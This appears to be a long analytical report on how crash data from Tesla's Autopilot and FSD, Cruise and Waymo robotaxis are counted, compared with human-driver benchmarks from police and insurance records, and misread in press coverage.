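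Tracing single crashes cannot produce a crash rate. Lambert picks fatal crashes because the press covers them and names the victims, so nearly 4,000 reports have yielded only nine cases. The thousands of crashes in which someone broke a wrist or nobody was hurt remain unidentified. Lambert also starts with crashes in which driver assistance was on, so the list has no similar deaths with the system off for comparison.

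### "Engaged" doesn't mean "caused"

When Tesla marks a crash "Verified Engaged", it has confirmed from the car's data that the system was on. The order covers the last 30 seconds before a crash, so the system may have been off at impact. The label also doesn't establish that the system was at fault.

In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA had access to the narratives and reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. It set aside 165 because another vehicle was at fault, 81 because Autopilot was unrelated or not fully on, and 131 because it couldn't tell what had happened. These exclusions made up 39 percent of the total. The share was higher among the fatal crashes from crash reporting order filings between August 2022 and August 2023, where NHTSA excluded nine of 14 on one of these grounds. Anyone who had counted all 14 as Autopilot deaths would have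 been wrong about most of them, or at least unable to show that they were right.

One of Lambert's own cases shows that the cause of a crash can remain unclear even when the automaker confirms its system was engaged. In May 2026 Steven Alvarez, 23, died in Clute, Texas, when a Model 3 left the road, went through a park fence and hit an empty swimming pool. Police suspected a medical episode. Tesla reported its system as verified engaged at 104 mph, on what it classed as a street. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* gives three possible explanations and says it doesn't know which is right. Neither Autopilot nor FSD normally drives that fast on a residential street, so the driver may have pressed the accelerator, perhaps involuntarily during a medical emergency. The reported speed could also be wrong, or the system may have contributed in a way the public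 file doesn't show.

A month later, in Katy, Texas, a Model 3 on FSD drove straight past the end of a residential street and into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver told police about passing out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Within four days, Tesla executive Ashok Elluswamy wrote on X that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car had reached 73 mph (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, supports Elluswamy's account of the pedal and gives a speed of more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

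Tesla was right about the pedal, and anyone who took "FSD engaged" to mean that FSD caused the crash would have been misled. The Next Web went too far the other way in writing that NTSB had blamed the driver, since the agency hasn't determined a cause yet. Lambert complains that Tesla released this detail within days while withholding the same kind of detail about other deaths. That complaint seems fair, because it's hard to see why pedal data would be a trade secret in the Clute crash if it isn't one in the Katy crash.

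Comparing similar crashes can raise a question that no single crash would. In two crashes only weeks apart, in Lake Mary, Florida, and Mesa, Arizona, a Model 3 with driver assistance engaged was standing still in a live freeway lane when another vehicle hit it from behind, and the driver died. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, notes that Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped. The system may have braked for something that wasn't there. But Autopilot is also designed to stop the car when a driver ignores its warnings, so the drivers may have been asleep or ill. The redacted narratives might well show which explanation is correct.

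A driver's mistake doesn't rule out a defect in the system either. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes for which NHTSA could work out the timing, an attentive driver would have seen the hazard five seconds or more before the crash. The agency took this as evidence that Autopilot didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive.

### The Post's count and the Journal's videos

Before Lambert, the Washington Post analyzed NHTSA's data in June 2023 and counted 736 Autopilot crashes since 2019, 17 of them fatal. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Involved In 736 Crashes And 17 Deaths* adds that a year earlier NHTSA had tied only three deaths to the system. Eleven of the 17 deaths had happened since May 2022, a period in which Tesla expanded FSD from about 12,000 cars to nearly 400,000.

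The Post had this count but no mileage data, so it couldn't calculate a rate per mile. The file also didn't always show whether Autopilot or FSD was on, as *Dark Side Of Tesla Autopilot* (Kothari, 2023) pointed out.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, told the Post that Tesla was having more severe and fatal crashes "than people in a normal data set", according to George Mason University's *Washington Post quotes Missy Cummings on Tesla's Autopilot* (2023). The 17 deadly crashes are 2.3 percent of the 736 crashes, a much larger share than in police files. But Tesla learns mainly of crashes that set off an airbag or other restraint, so the share would be high regardless of how Autopilot affected safety.

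The Wall Street Journal went further in 2024 and tried to find out what had happened in individual crashes. It gathered crash reports from the states and matched them to Tesla's redacted filings, much as Lambert did later. ConsumerAffairs' *Investigators think they know why Teslas crash while in Autopilot* reports that the Journal could match more than 200 of about 1,000 filings, and Notebookcheck gives the exact number as 222. The car had veered suddenly in 44 of the matched crashes and had failed to stop or yield for something in its way in 31.

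The Journal also obtained computers from salvaged Teslas and had hackers extract the raw Autopilot data, without relying on Tesla to provide it. It then paired the data with footage from the cars' cameras. Owners can download some data themselves, but an expert has to access the computer to see what the cameras recorded and how the software processed it, as Carscoops' *New Investigation Suggests Tesla And NHTSA Withheld Info Surrounding Autopilot Crashes* explains.

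One of the crashes killed Steven Hendrickson, a 35-year-old father of two. He was driving to work on Autopilot in Fontana, California, at about 2:30 a.m. in May 2021 when an overturned truck appeared ahead, according to VoiceTube's transcript of the Journal's video. In an earlier video, also transcribed on VoiceTube, the Journal used dashcam footage of a Model X on Autopilot that hit stopped police vehicles in Texas at 54 mph and injured five officers.

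Footage like this is the strongest evidence any newsroom has obtained of how Autopilot fails, but it is much weaker evidence of how often. The Journal could match only about a fifth of the filings, and which ones it matched depended on what the states recorded and released. The two types of failure account for 75 of the 222 crashes, which is reason to look hard at how the system detects obstacles but can't be used to estimate their share of all Autopilot crashes.

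### Tesla's reply, and the crash in Key Largo

Tesla published a reply to a December 2023 Post article about individual crashes, but not to the Post's earlier count of 736. One of the crashes in the article happened in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

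Tesla called the article "particularly egregious" and said that the Post had left out the most important facts. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee was pressing the accelerator to hold 60, and the screen displayed a warning that cruise control would not brake. McGee told police, "I expect to be the driver and be responsible for this." The families had sued McGee and settled before suing Tesla. Tesla also cited its fleet-wide crash rates, which don't help determine what happened in a single crash.

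The points about McGee are good, and the Post's article should have included them. But Tesla held most of the data on the crash it was describing, and the lawsuit uncovered data that Tesla had not handed over.

The dispute was over a file called the collision snapshot. Within about three minutes of the crash, the Model S had sent Tesla's servers a package of video, event recorder data and messages between the car's components. The car then deleted its own copy, leaving Tesla with the only one. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025), which draws on Lambert's reading of the trial record, says police and the families' lawyers spent years trying to get the file while Tesla maintained that it didn't have the data.

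The families' experts eventually copied the memory in the car's Autopilot computer and found traces of the deleted file and of its successful upload, so Tesla could no longer say there was nothing to look for. Tesla then located the snapshot on its servers. Its lawyers told the jury that the company had handled the matter clumsily but had not set out to hide anything.

The recovered data supported both sides. It confirmed that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, but the families' expert also used it to argue that Autosteer had been steering, that the car had given no warning to take over immediately, and that its map marked the area as one where Autosteer should be restricted. That last point is close to what the redacted operating-area field covers. The public learned the answer six years after the crash, and only because the case went to trial.

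In August 2025 the jury put 33 percent of the blame on Tesla. It awarded about $43 million in compensation from Tesla and $200 million in punitive damages, or $243 million in all. CBT News reported that Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it.

Tesla has appealed, and the appeal was still open in July 2026. On July 9, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's. They want the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which they say is the limit under Florida law. That cut would reduce the total to about $172 million.

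The jury's 33 percent is a judgment about one crash under one state's law, made after hearing paid experts from both sides, not a measurement. The trial evidence has more lasting value because reporters can read it for themselves, but there may not be much more of it. Electrek noted that Tesla has settled case after case since the verdict. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports one such settlement, over a fatal 2023 crash that had led NHTSA to open a defect investigation. Families have good reason to accept these settlements, but settling usually keeps the car's data from the public.

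### Nine people who watched the clips

Reuters interviewed nine former data labelers and a former Tesla self-driving engineer for the May 2026 investigation that also challenged Tesla's statistics. The labelers had annotated video from customers' cars to train FSD.

The labelers described FSD failing to pull over for emergency vehicles, crowding motorcyclists and not braking on freeway exits. In one clip a Tesla hit a concrete wall. Two remembered videos from 2025 in which cars on FSD nearly hit children. Two said they had seen drivers take over at the last second because the system hadn't recognized pedestrians in a crosswalk. Seven of the nine said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them.

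Reuters did not see the videos, so its account relies on people's memories. Each labeler saw only the clips Tesla had assigned, and a team that trains software presumably gets a disproportionate number of failures. Someone who watches mistakes all day will form a low opinion of the driver, whether it is a person or software. The nine people were also a small part of an office that had grown to about 300, and former employees who talk to reporters may not be typical of those who worked there.

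Still, several labelers independently described the same failures, some of which other people had already documented, such as cars passing stopped school buses. The access rules could also have led labelers to understate the problem. Tesla restricted footage of near-misses with pedestrians to a special group, which staff called the "trauma team", so most labelers may never have seen the worst footage. Their accounts are good evidence that these failures happen but provide almost no evidence of how often.

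They told Reuters that a screen on the office wall displayed the number of miles between driver interventions. One of them said the number "would go up and down like the stock market", without steady improvement. If that's right, Tesla tracks how often drivers have to intervene when using FSD, which its published crash rates leave out. This may be the most useful thing they told Reuters, because a regulator or a court could request that data specifically.

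### Cruise and the missing seconds of video

All of these methods aim to obtain the company's narrative of a crash. But a public narrative can still leave out the worst part, as happened at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company.

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

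Cruise accurately told reporters that its car had braked hard to reduce the impact, but the footage it showed some of them ended before the dragging. Its first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it only the part of the video up to the first stop, and that it learned of the rest from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

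Cruise disputed this, saying it had played the department the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had meant to rely on the video to inform regulators in their meetings. Poor internet connections had interrupted the playback in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging aloud, although many employees already knew about it. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

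A human driver caused the crash, but without the full video, the official version would have included the false claim that the robotaxi responded as well as it could. No statistical check would have caught that error, because the crash was already in the count. Reporters seem to have quickly seen the need for the video. NHTSA's log of public-records requests shows that on October 26, two days after the suspension, Bay Area journalist Matthias Gafni asked for any video that Cruise had shown the agency's investigators.

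## Comparing driverless cars with police-reported crashes

Robotaxi companies have had to report contacts too minor for a human driver to report. Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report damage of any amount, and NHTSA's order was similarly strict until June 2025. More than half of all crashes are never reported to police, according to an estimate that Teoh and colleagues cite. A robotaxi fleet that drove exactly like the average person would therefore seem to crash far more often than human drivers if its reports were compared with police data.

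Waymo estimates that no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph in 41 percent of the collisions it has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Comparing the number of all these reports per mile with the rate in police records therefore largely means comparing minor scrapes with more serious crashes.

### Three ways to match the counts

Researchers can add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total, but the size of the correction is uncertain. Waymo's safety page gives the unreported share of property-damage crashes as 60 percent in one place and 69.7 percent in another, which means multiplying the recorded number by 2.5 or by 3.3. They also have to assume that unreported human crashes resemble the minor crashes that robotaxi companies report. The estimates come partly from a telephone survey, and respondents may not remember a minor bump as a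 crash.

Researchers can limit the comparison to crashes with a serious injury or an airbag deployment, which both driverless-car companies and police are much more likely to record than minor ones. This leaves few crashes to count, so a fleet needs to drive many more miles before the result is reliable.

The remaining option is to read the company's account of each crash and judge whether a human driver would have reported it. Teoh and Kidd did this in 2017 for Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, and found a crash rate 64 percent lower than human drivers'. The method is slow and depends on the reader's judgment.

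*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by comparing only the mix of crash types, under stricter and looser assumptions about what the police would record. This method needs no mileage data, so the study can include every company that files reports, but it can't show whether robotaxis crash more or less often than human drivers.

### Waymo's own comparison

Kusano, Scanlon and their colleagues at Waymo combine the first two remedies. They take Waymo's reports to NHTSA about cars without a human driver and drop the crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo or it was parked in a proper space, because police databases wouldn't count the Waymo as a crashed vehicle in those cases.

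The human benchmark covers police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. It is based on the number of crashed vehicles rather than the number of crashes, which gives a much higher rate. In 2022, American police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles.

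Researchers then adjust for where in each city Waymo's taxis drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If humans do a quarter of their driving downtown and Waymo does three quarters of its driving there, the human average is 3 crashes per million miles, but the fair benchmark for Waymo is 5. The researchers can't yet adjust for time of day in the same way, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

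These are the results through June 2026, in crashed vehicles per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Benchmark raised for unreported crashes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | Yes, for 32% unreported |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | No |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | No |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | No |

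Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark for injuries would be 2.56, and Waymo would still have 74 percent fewer.

Waymo's advantage is largest at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. The advantage is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected. A robotaxi can avoid running a red light, but it has less control over whether another driver hits it from behind.

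Waymo's first study of this kind, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury but only 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes of all kinds, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. Waymo's website now features crashes with injuries or airbag deployments and gives the police-reported comparison only in downloadable files. This favors the outcomes where Waymo does best, though they are also the most important and the easiest to match. Waymo's release notes (2025) link to older versions of the data and explain changes in method, so outsiders can see the effect of each revision. Tesla, by contrast, removed its old figures when it revised its Autopilot reports.

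### The dispute with Missy Cummings

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, has argued that Waymo's and Cruise's robotaxis had more non-fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo objects to such comparisons because the thresholds for reporting a crash are different for automated vehicles and human drivers.

The IIHS study's data show how much the threshold for counting a crash matters. They include 372 reported crashes of driverless Waymos on public roads between 2021 and 2024, or 7.4 per million miles over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. By these figures, Waymos crashed 1.8 times as often as human drivers, but IIHS concluded from the same reports that they crashed 68 percent less often.

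The evidence supports Waymo over Cummings on Waymo's own cars, at least for crashes that police would normally record. Cummings could still be right about small bumps. Robotaxis may well have more of them than people do, since nobody has a reliable human benchmark for comparison. IIHS couldn't test the claim about Cruise because the company didn't publish the necessary mileage. Cruise's reports were about twice as likely as Waymo's to describe a crash that a person would report to the police (35 percent against 18).

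### How IIHS sorted the reports

Eric Teoh, David Kidd and Luke Riexinger published their study in July 2026. Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo's researchers on a checklist of good practice for such comparisons, but IIHS sorted the crashes and built the human benchmark itself.

The researchers cut the 1,692 records to 977 incidents, then excluded another 239. Of these, 107 had a human driving, 88 happened off public roads, and 76 weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. Some incidents fell into more than one group. The researchers also excluded two incidents with hardly any narrative, which left 736 crashes involving Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies.

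For each crash, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and didn't carry a well-known company's name. They couldn't rely on repair costs or towing, because a light tap can break an exposed sensor and leave a robotaxi unable to drive. They answered yes if an airbag had deployed, and probably no if someone complained of pain but left the scene. If two of the three researchers agreed, the case was settled, and all three discussed the rest.

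The researchers judged 80 crashes to be police-reportable, 79 to be maybes and 577 not to be reportable. To be cautious, they counted every maybe as a yes, which gave 159 "possibly police-reportable" crashes, or 22 percent. The pattern looks sensible, since they judged 72 percent of T-bone crashes reportable but only 7 percent of those in which a vehicle was backing up.

Waymo accounted for 89 of the 159, and in 64 of those nobody was in the driver's seat. The cars had driven 49.96 million driverless miles. On the same kinds of road, in the same areas and years, people had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in 221,992 million miles. The rates per million miles and their ratio are

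$$\frac{64}{49.96}=1.28\qquad\qquad\frac{901{,}525}{221{,}992}=4.06\qquad\qquad\frac{1.28}{4.06}=0.315$$

The ratio rounds to 0.32, or 68 percent fewer crashes. Its uncertainty comes almost entirely from the 64, because the human count is so large that chance hardly affects it. A standard approximation gives the 95 percent interval:

$$0.315\times e^{\pm1.96/\sqrt{64}}\approx 0.25\ \text{to}\ 0.40$$

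Waymo therefore had between 60 and 75 percent fewer crashes, as far as chance is concerned.

For crashes with a known injury, the reduction was 81 percent, based on 14 Waymo crashes. Waymos hit the car in front 91 percent less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40 percent less often, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. Some types of crash were too rare to draw conclusions from. Waymo's rate of collisions with cyclists, for instance, was 19 percent higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo had only three such collisions.

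The researchers thought the Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. The journalist Kai Williams reached a similar view of 45 serious Waymo crashes, saying on the podcast Smart Driving Cars that many were other drivers' fault. These judgments help explain why the cars crash, but they can't replace the comparison of crash rates, because they depend heavily on Waymo's own accounts and because the human benchmark also includes many drivers who did nothing wrong.

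### City by city

The reduction varied a lot between cities:

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

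The Austin figure is based on only two crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, and the study doesn't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than people there. (IIHS's own summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives the figure as 4 percent higher; the difference is due to rounding.)

Waymo and the human drivers also divided their miles differently among the cities. Phoenix supplied 56 percent of Waymo's miles but 43 percent of the human ones, and Los Angeles 10 percent against 41. That could distort the overall rate, as the mix of highways and city streets did for Autopilot. To check, one can work out how often people would have crashed if they had divided their driving among the cities as Waymo did:

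$$\frac{28.2\times4.63+16.0\times2.40+5.2\times4.01+0.6\times3.48}{50.0}=3.84$$

Waymo's rate of 1.28 is 67 percent below the human rate of 3.84, so the mix of cities hardly affects the result. Matching the years as well gives 69 percent, but that figure relies more on the human mileage for 2024, which looks odd. The official mileage estimate for Phoenix fell by 18 percent in a year, while San Francisco's rose by 29 percent. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the states report.

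Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the surprisingly small reduction in San Francisco might reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable, and the study's numbers support this. In the San Francisco area, 53 percent of the human crashes on record involved an injury, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix and 44 percent in Los Angeles. It seems much more likely that a smaller share of minor crashes around San Francisco ends up in police records than that people there have unusually few of them. Part of the contrast with Phoenix comes from Arizona's lower reporting threshold of $300. For injury crashes alone, San Francisco is close to the other cities. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate there, 82 percent lower in Phoenix and 78 percent lower in Los Angeles, though the San Francisco figure is based on only five Waymo crashes.

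The IIHS rates can also serve as a check on Waymo's benchmark. These are human injury crashes per million miles, after removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes:

| Area | Waymo's benchmark | IIHS's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.28 |

The IIHS and Waymo benchmarks are close for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but for San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high. IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its taxis drive most. Waymo's approach is better in principle, but the choice has a large effect. The Bay Area accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles and 54 percent of the injury crashes that its benchmark predicts.

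Replacing Waymo's San Francisco rate with the IIHS rate, while keeping the correction for unreported crashes, would reduce the overall advantage in injury crashes from 82 to 71 percent. Dropping the correction as well would lower it to 57 percent, which is still a large reduction in crashes and about as pessimistic an estimate as these data allow.

### How far off the IIHS result could be

The weakest part of the study is its judgment about which crashes a reasonable person would report. If the researchers had counted only the crashes they were sure about, 25 would have remained, 88 percent fewer than the 203 police-reported crashes Waymo would have had at the human rate. For the count to reach 203, the researchers would have to have been wrong about 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they dismissed. Many of those decisions are surely debatable, but it is unlikely that so many were wrong.

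The researchers also checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the reports, such as a police source or an investigation. These signs appeared in 68 percent of the crashes they had coded as yes, 42 percent of the maybes and 16 percent of the rest. They concluded that their coding was consistent and, if anything, overcounted the robotaxis' reportable crashes. The first conclusion is fair, but the second doesn't follow from the numbers. Sixteen percent of the 577 remaining crashes is about 92, and adding the other two groups brings the total to about 180, more than the 159 they counted as reportable.

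If the same percentages held for driverless Waymos, police would have been involved in about 83 of their crashes, and the reduction would be 59 percent instead of 68. The 59 percent figure is probably too low, because an officer may deal with a stopped robotaxi without filing a crash report.

Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes, which matters mainly for injuries. Eighteen of the 33 crashes with people on board caused only property damage, compared with 25 of the 31 with an empty car. If the empty cars had carried passengers and caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, Waymo's advantage would be 66 percent instead of 75, counting crashes of unknown severity as injuries on both sides. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injuries. This suggests that empty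 seats explain only a small part of the result.

Waymo supplied the mileage itself, but 64 crashes would match the human rate only if the cars had driven 16 million miles, less than a third of what the company reported.

The study also leaves out freeways, where Waymo didn't yet drive without a human and where people had 22 percent of their police-reported crashes. Its data end in December 2024, so it covers less than a fifth of the miles Waymo had driven by June 2026. The cars and software have changed since then, and the study doesn't include Atlanta. A robotaxi that does better than the average driver may still be less safe than a careful one, because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

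Waymo told Streetsblog USA that the research "confirms our previous peer-reviewed analyses". It does confirm that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers in the same areas. But the main IIHS figure covers all police-reportable crashes, so it can't confirm the 95 percent reduction in serious crashes. Waymo classified only two of the 64 crashes as causing a serious injury.

### Tesla's robotaxis

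Tesla's robotaxi service began in June 2025, too late for the IIHS study. Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's files between July 2025 and September 2026. A safety monitor was in the front seat in 19 of them, and the car was driverless in the other 24. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, writes that the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi, had eight crashes on file by November, four of them with a human supervising.

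News outlets had been turning such counts into comparisons with human drivers since early in the year. TechSpot worked with nine crashes in about 500,000 miles. By February 2026 the count had reached 14, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) and EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by those 14 crashes and got one per 57,000 miles. How bad this looks depends on the human figure next to it:

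| Human figure | Miles per crash | Tesla's robotaxis seem to crash |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's benchmark for minor collisions | 229,000 | 4.0 times as often |
| Police-reported crashes, nationwide | 500,000 | 8.8 times as often |
| The same, adjusted for unreported crashes | 200,000 | 3.5 times as often |

None of these figures for human drivers covers the same events as Tesla's reports to NHTSA. Tesla's benchmark for minor collisions, for example, leaves out most parking-lot bumps. The nine crashes that Electrek listed in January included an animal struck at 27 mph, a collision while reversing at 6 mph and a fixed object hit in a parking lot. IIHS would have excluded the parking-lot crash because it didn't happen on a public road.

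Later reports include even more minor incidents. Loynds mentions contact with an SUV at 0.4 mph. In Dallas in September, a Model Y drove over a pothole at 29 mph, and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. Tesla's report to NHTSA classed the incident as a minor injury with hospitalization, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*.

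The 500,000-mile figure is also flawed because it counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles. When each vehicle is counted, the rate for American drivers is one police-reported crash about every 304,000 miles. On Austin's non-freeway roads, it is one every 287,000 miles.

The same arithmetic gives a misleading result for Waymo. Its 372 driverless reports amount to one per 134,000 miles, compared with one crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, which would make Waymo 3.7 times as crash-prone. But IIHS found that Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers.

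These figures don't show that Tesla's driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Motorhead puts their mileage at nearly 2 million by the end of September. At Austin's human rate, 2 million miles would produce about seven police-reported crashes. Tesla's cars had 24 driverless crashes, and the comparison depends on how many of those a reasonable person would have reported. If the share were the same as for Waymo's driverless cars (17 percent), Tesla would have about four, fewer than human drivers, but at Cruise's share (37 percent) it would have about nine, which is more. Tesla's share is probably higher than it would have been under the old rules, because by the time its service started, NHTSA had stopped asking for reports of many of the slightest contacts. Even a correct count wouldn't settle much yet, since drivers who average seven crashes over that distance could easily have anywhere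 from 3 to 12.

The mileage is uncertain too. In mid-August, Electrek put Tesla's driverless total at less than 0.2 percent of Waymo's 220 million miles, or under 440,000 miles. Tesla's fleet was growing quickly, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that it had 1,000 robotaxis by October. But adding 1.5 million miles in about six weeks would be a large increase, so one of the two totals may be wrong. If Tesla had driven only 1 million miles, three or four reportable crashes would give it the same crash rate as human drivers.

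Comparing one robotaxi company with another avoids the problem of unreported human crashes. Tesla filed 24 driverless reports in 2 million miles, or 12 per million miles, compared with 7.4 for Waymo. But Waymo's rate comes from an IIHS sample that excludes about a quarter of all reports. Adding back the same share would raise it to about 10, and the remaining gap could be chance. The comparison still doesn't favor Tesla, because most of Waymo's reports date from when companies had to report nearly every contact.

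Tesla's supporters have misread the same files in the other direction. In August, EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) cited two incidents in which another driver had hit a stationary Tesla. Electrek, which estimated that the driverless fleet had covered less than 440,000 miles in total, attributed such a clean record to the small sample size. Human drivers in Austin would have had at most one or two police-reported crashes over that distance, and would have caused only some of them.

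Tesla no longer hides its robotaxi crash narratives, as Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported, so outsiders can now sort the crashes the way IIHS did. They will have to decide how to treat crashes that involve remote drivers. Motorhead found five in which a Tesla employee was steering the car remotely, usually after it had got stuck. Loynds notes that every remote takeover in the reports ended in a collision, but the reports cover only crashes, so they would not include takeovers that ended safely.

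IIHS excluded crashes in which a human was driving, and that rule would exclude these five crashes. The rule makes sense for a test of the software. But passengers and pedestrians are exposed to the whole service, including the remote operator, so a comparison used to support the claim that Tesla's robotaxis are safer than human drivers should include all five.

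## Using insurance claims as a second check

Studies of Waymo that use police records depend on someone's judgment about which minor crashes a human driver would have reported. With insurance claims, the other party in the crash decides whether to report it by filing a claim.

### How a crash becomes a claim

Suppose Ann reverses into Ben's car. Ben or his insurer asks Ann's insurer to pay for the repair. Ann's insurer compares the two drivers' accounts and decides whether Ann is legally responsible and for how much. This is a third-party liability claim, because the money goes to someone other than the insurer's customer. Ann's property damage liability coverage pays for Ben's bumper. If Ben was in the car and hurt his neck, her bodily injury liability coverage pays for that. Damage to Ann's own car falls under a separate part of her policy and isn't a liability claim.

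Police records would probably miss this crash, which happened on private property and did little damage. They could also miss the neck injury if the pain started the next day. Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), has worked with Waymo on claims data since at least 2023. According to Insurance Journal's *New Study Says Autonomous Vehicles Significantly Reduce BI/PD Claims* (2023), the two companies argued in their first study that claims give a more comprehensive picture than police databases because the standards for reporting them are more consistent.

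But liability claims leave out other crashes. If a stranger runs into the back of Ann's car at a red light, police count both cars, but only the stranger's insurer gets a liability claim. There is also no liability claim if Ann hits a tree in her own garden, pays Ben in cash for the damage, or drives off before anyone sees her license plate. The claim rate therefore roughly measures how often drivers cause damage to others. Waymo (2024) calls it a proxy for at-fault collisions, but an imperfect one, partly because in California and Arizona a driver who was 20 percent to blame can owe 20 percent of the other side's losses.

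Empty Waymo taxis have no one inside to be hurt, which distorts comparisons of injury rates. Liability claims also reduce this distortion. Liability insurance doesn't pay for injuries to the driver who caused the crash, so the figures for human drivers leave those injuries out.

### The study of 25.3 million miles

The 2023 study covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. There were no bodily injury claims, as Waymo (2023) announced, but human drivers would have had only about four over that distance, so the "100 percent" reduction is less impressive than it sounds. There were three property damage claims, or 0.78 per million miles, compared with about 12 expected for human drivers, or 3.26 per million miles.

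Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues published a larger study in December 2024, covering 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The figures for human drivers came from Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving.

The researchers matched the human claims to Waymo's service areas by ZIP code. The match is rough because insurers list a car under the address where its owner keeps it, so a San Franciscan's crash in Sacramento counts toward San Francisco. The human figures also include freeway trips, which have fewer crashes per mile and which Waymo's driverless cars weren't yet making. This difference probably makes Waymo look slightly worse by comparison.

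Di Lillo and colleagues also built a second benchmark from recent cars with modern driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking. This deals with the objection that any new car will look good next to the national fleet. The last column here follows from the published percentages:

| Liability claims in 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from all human drivers | Expected from drivers of recent cars |
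|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | about 64 |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | about 20 |

Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers as a whole. Compared with drivers of recent cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so newer equipment explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

Chance affects the injury estimate more because it is based on 2 claims, compared with 9 for property damage. If the human figures are treated as exact, the usual 95 percent intervals for those counts give a reduction of 78 to 95 percent in property damage claims and 72 to 99 percent in injury claims. Compared with recent cars, the lower ends fall to 73 and 64 percent.

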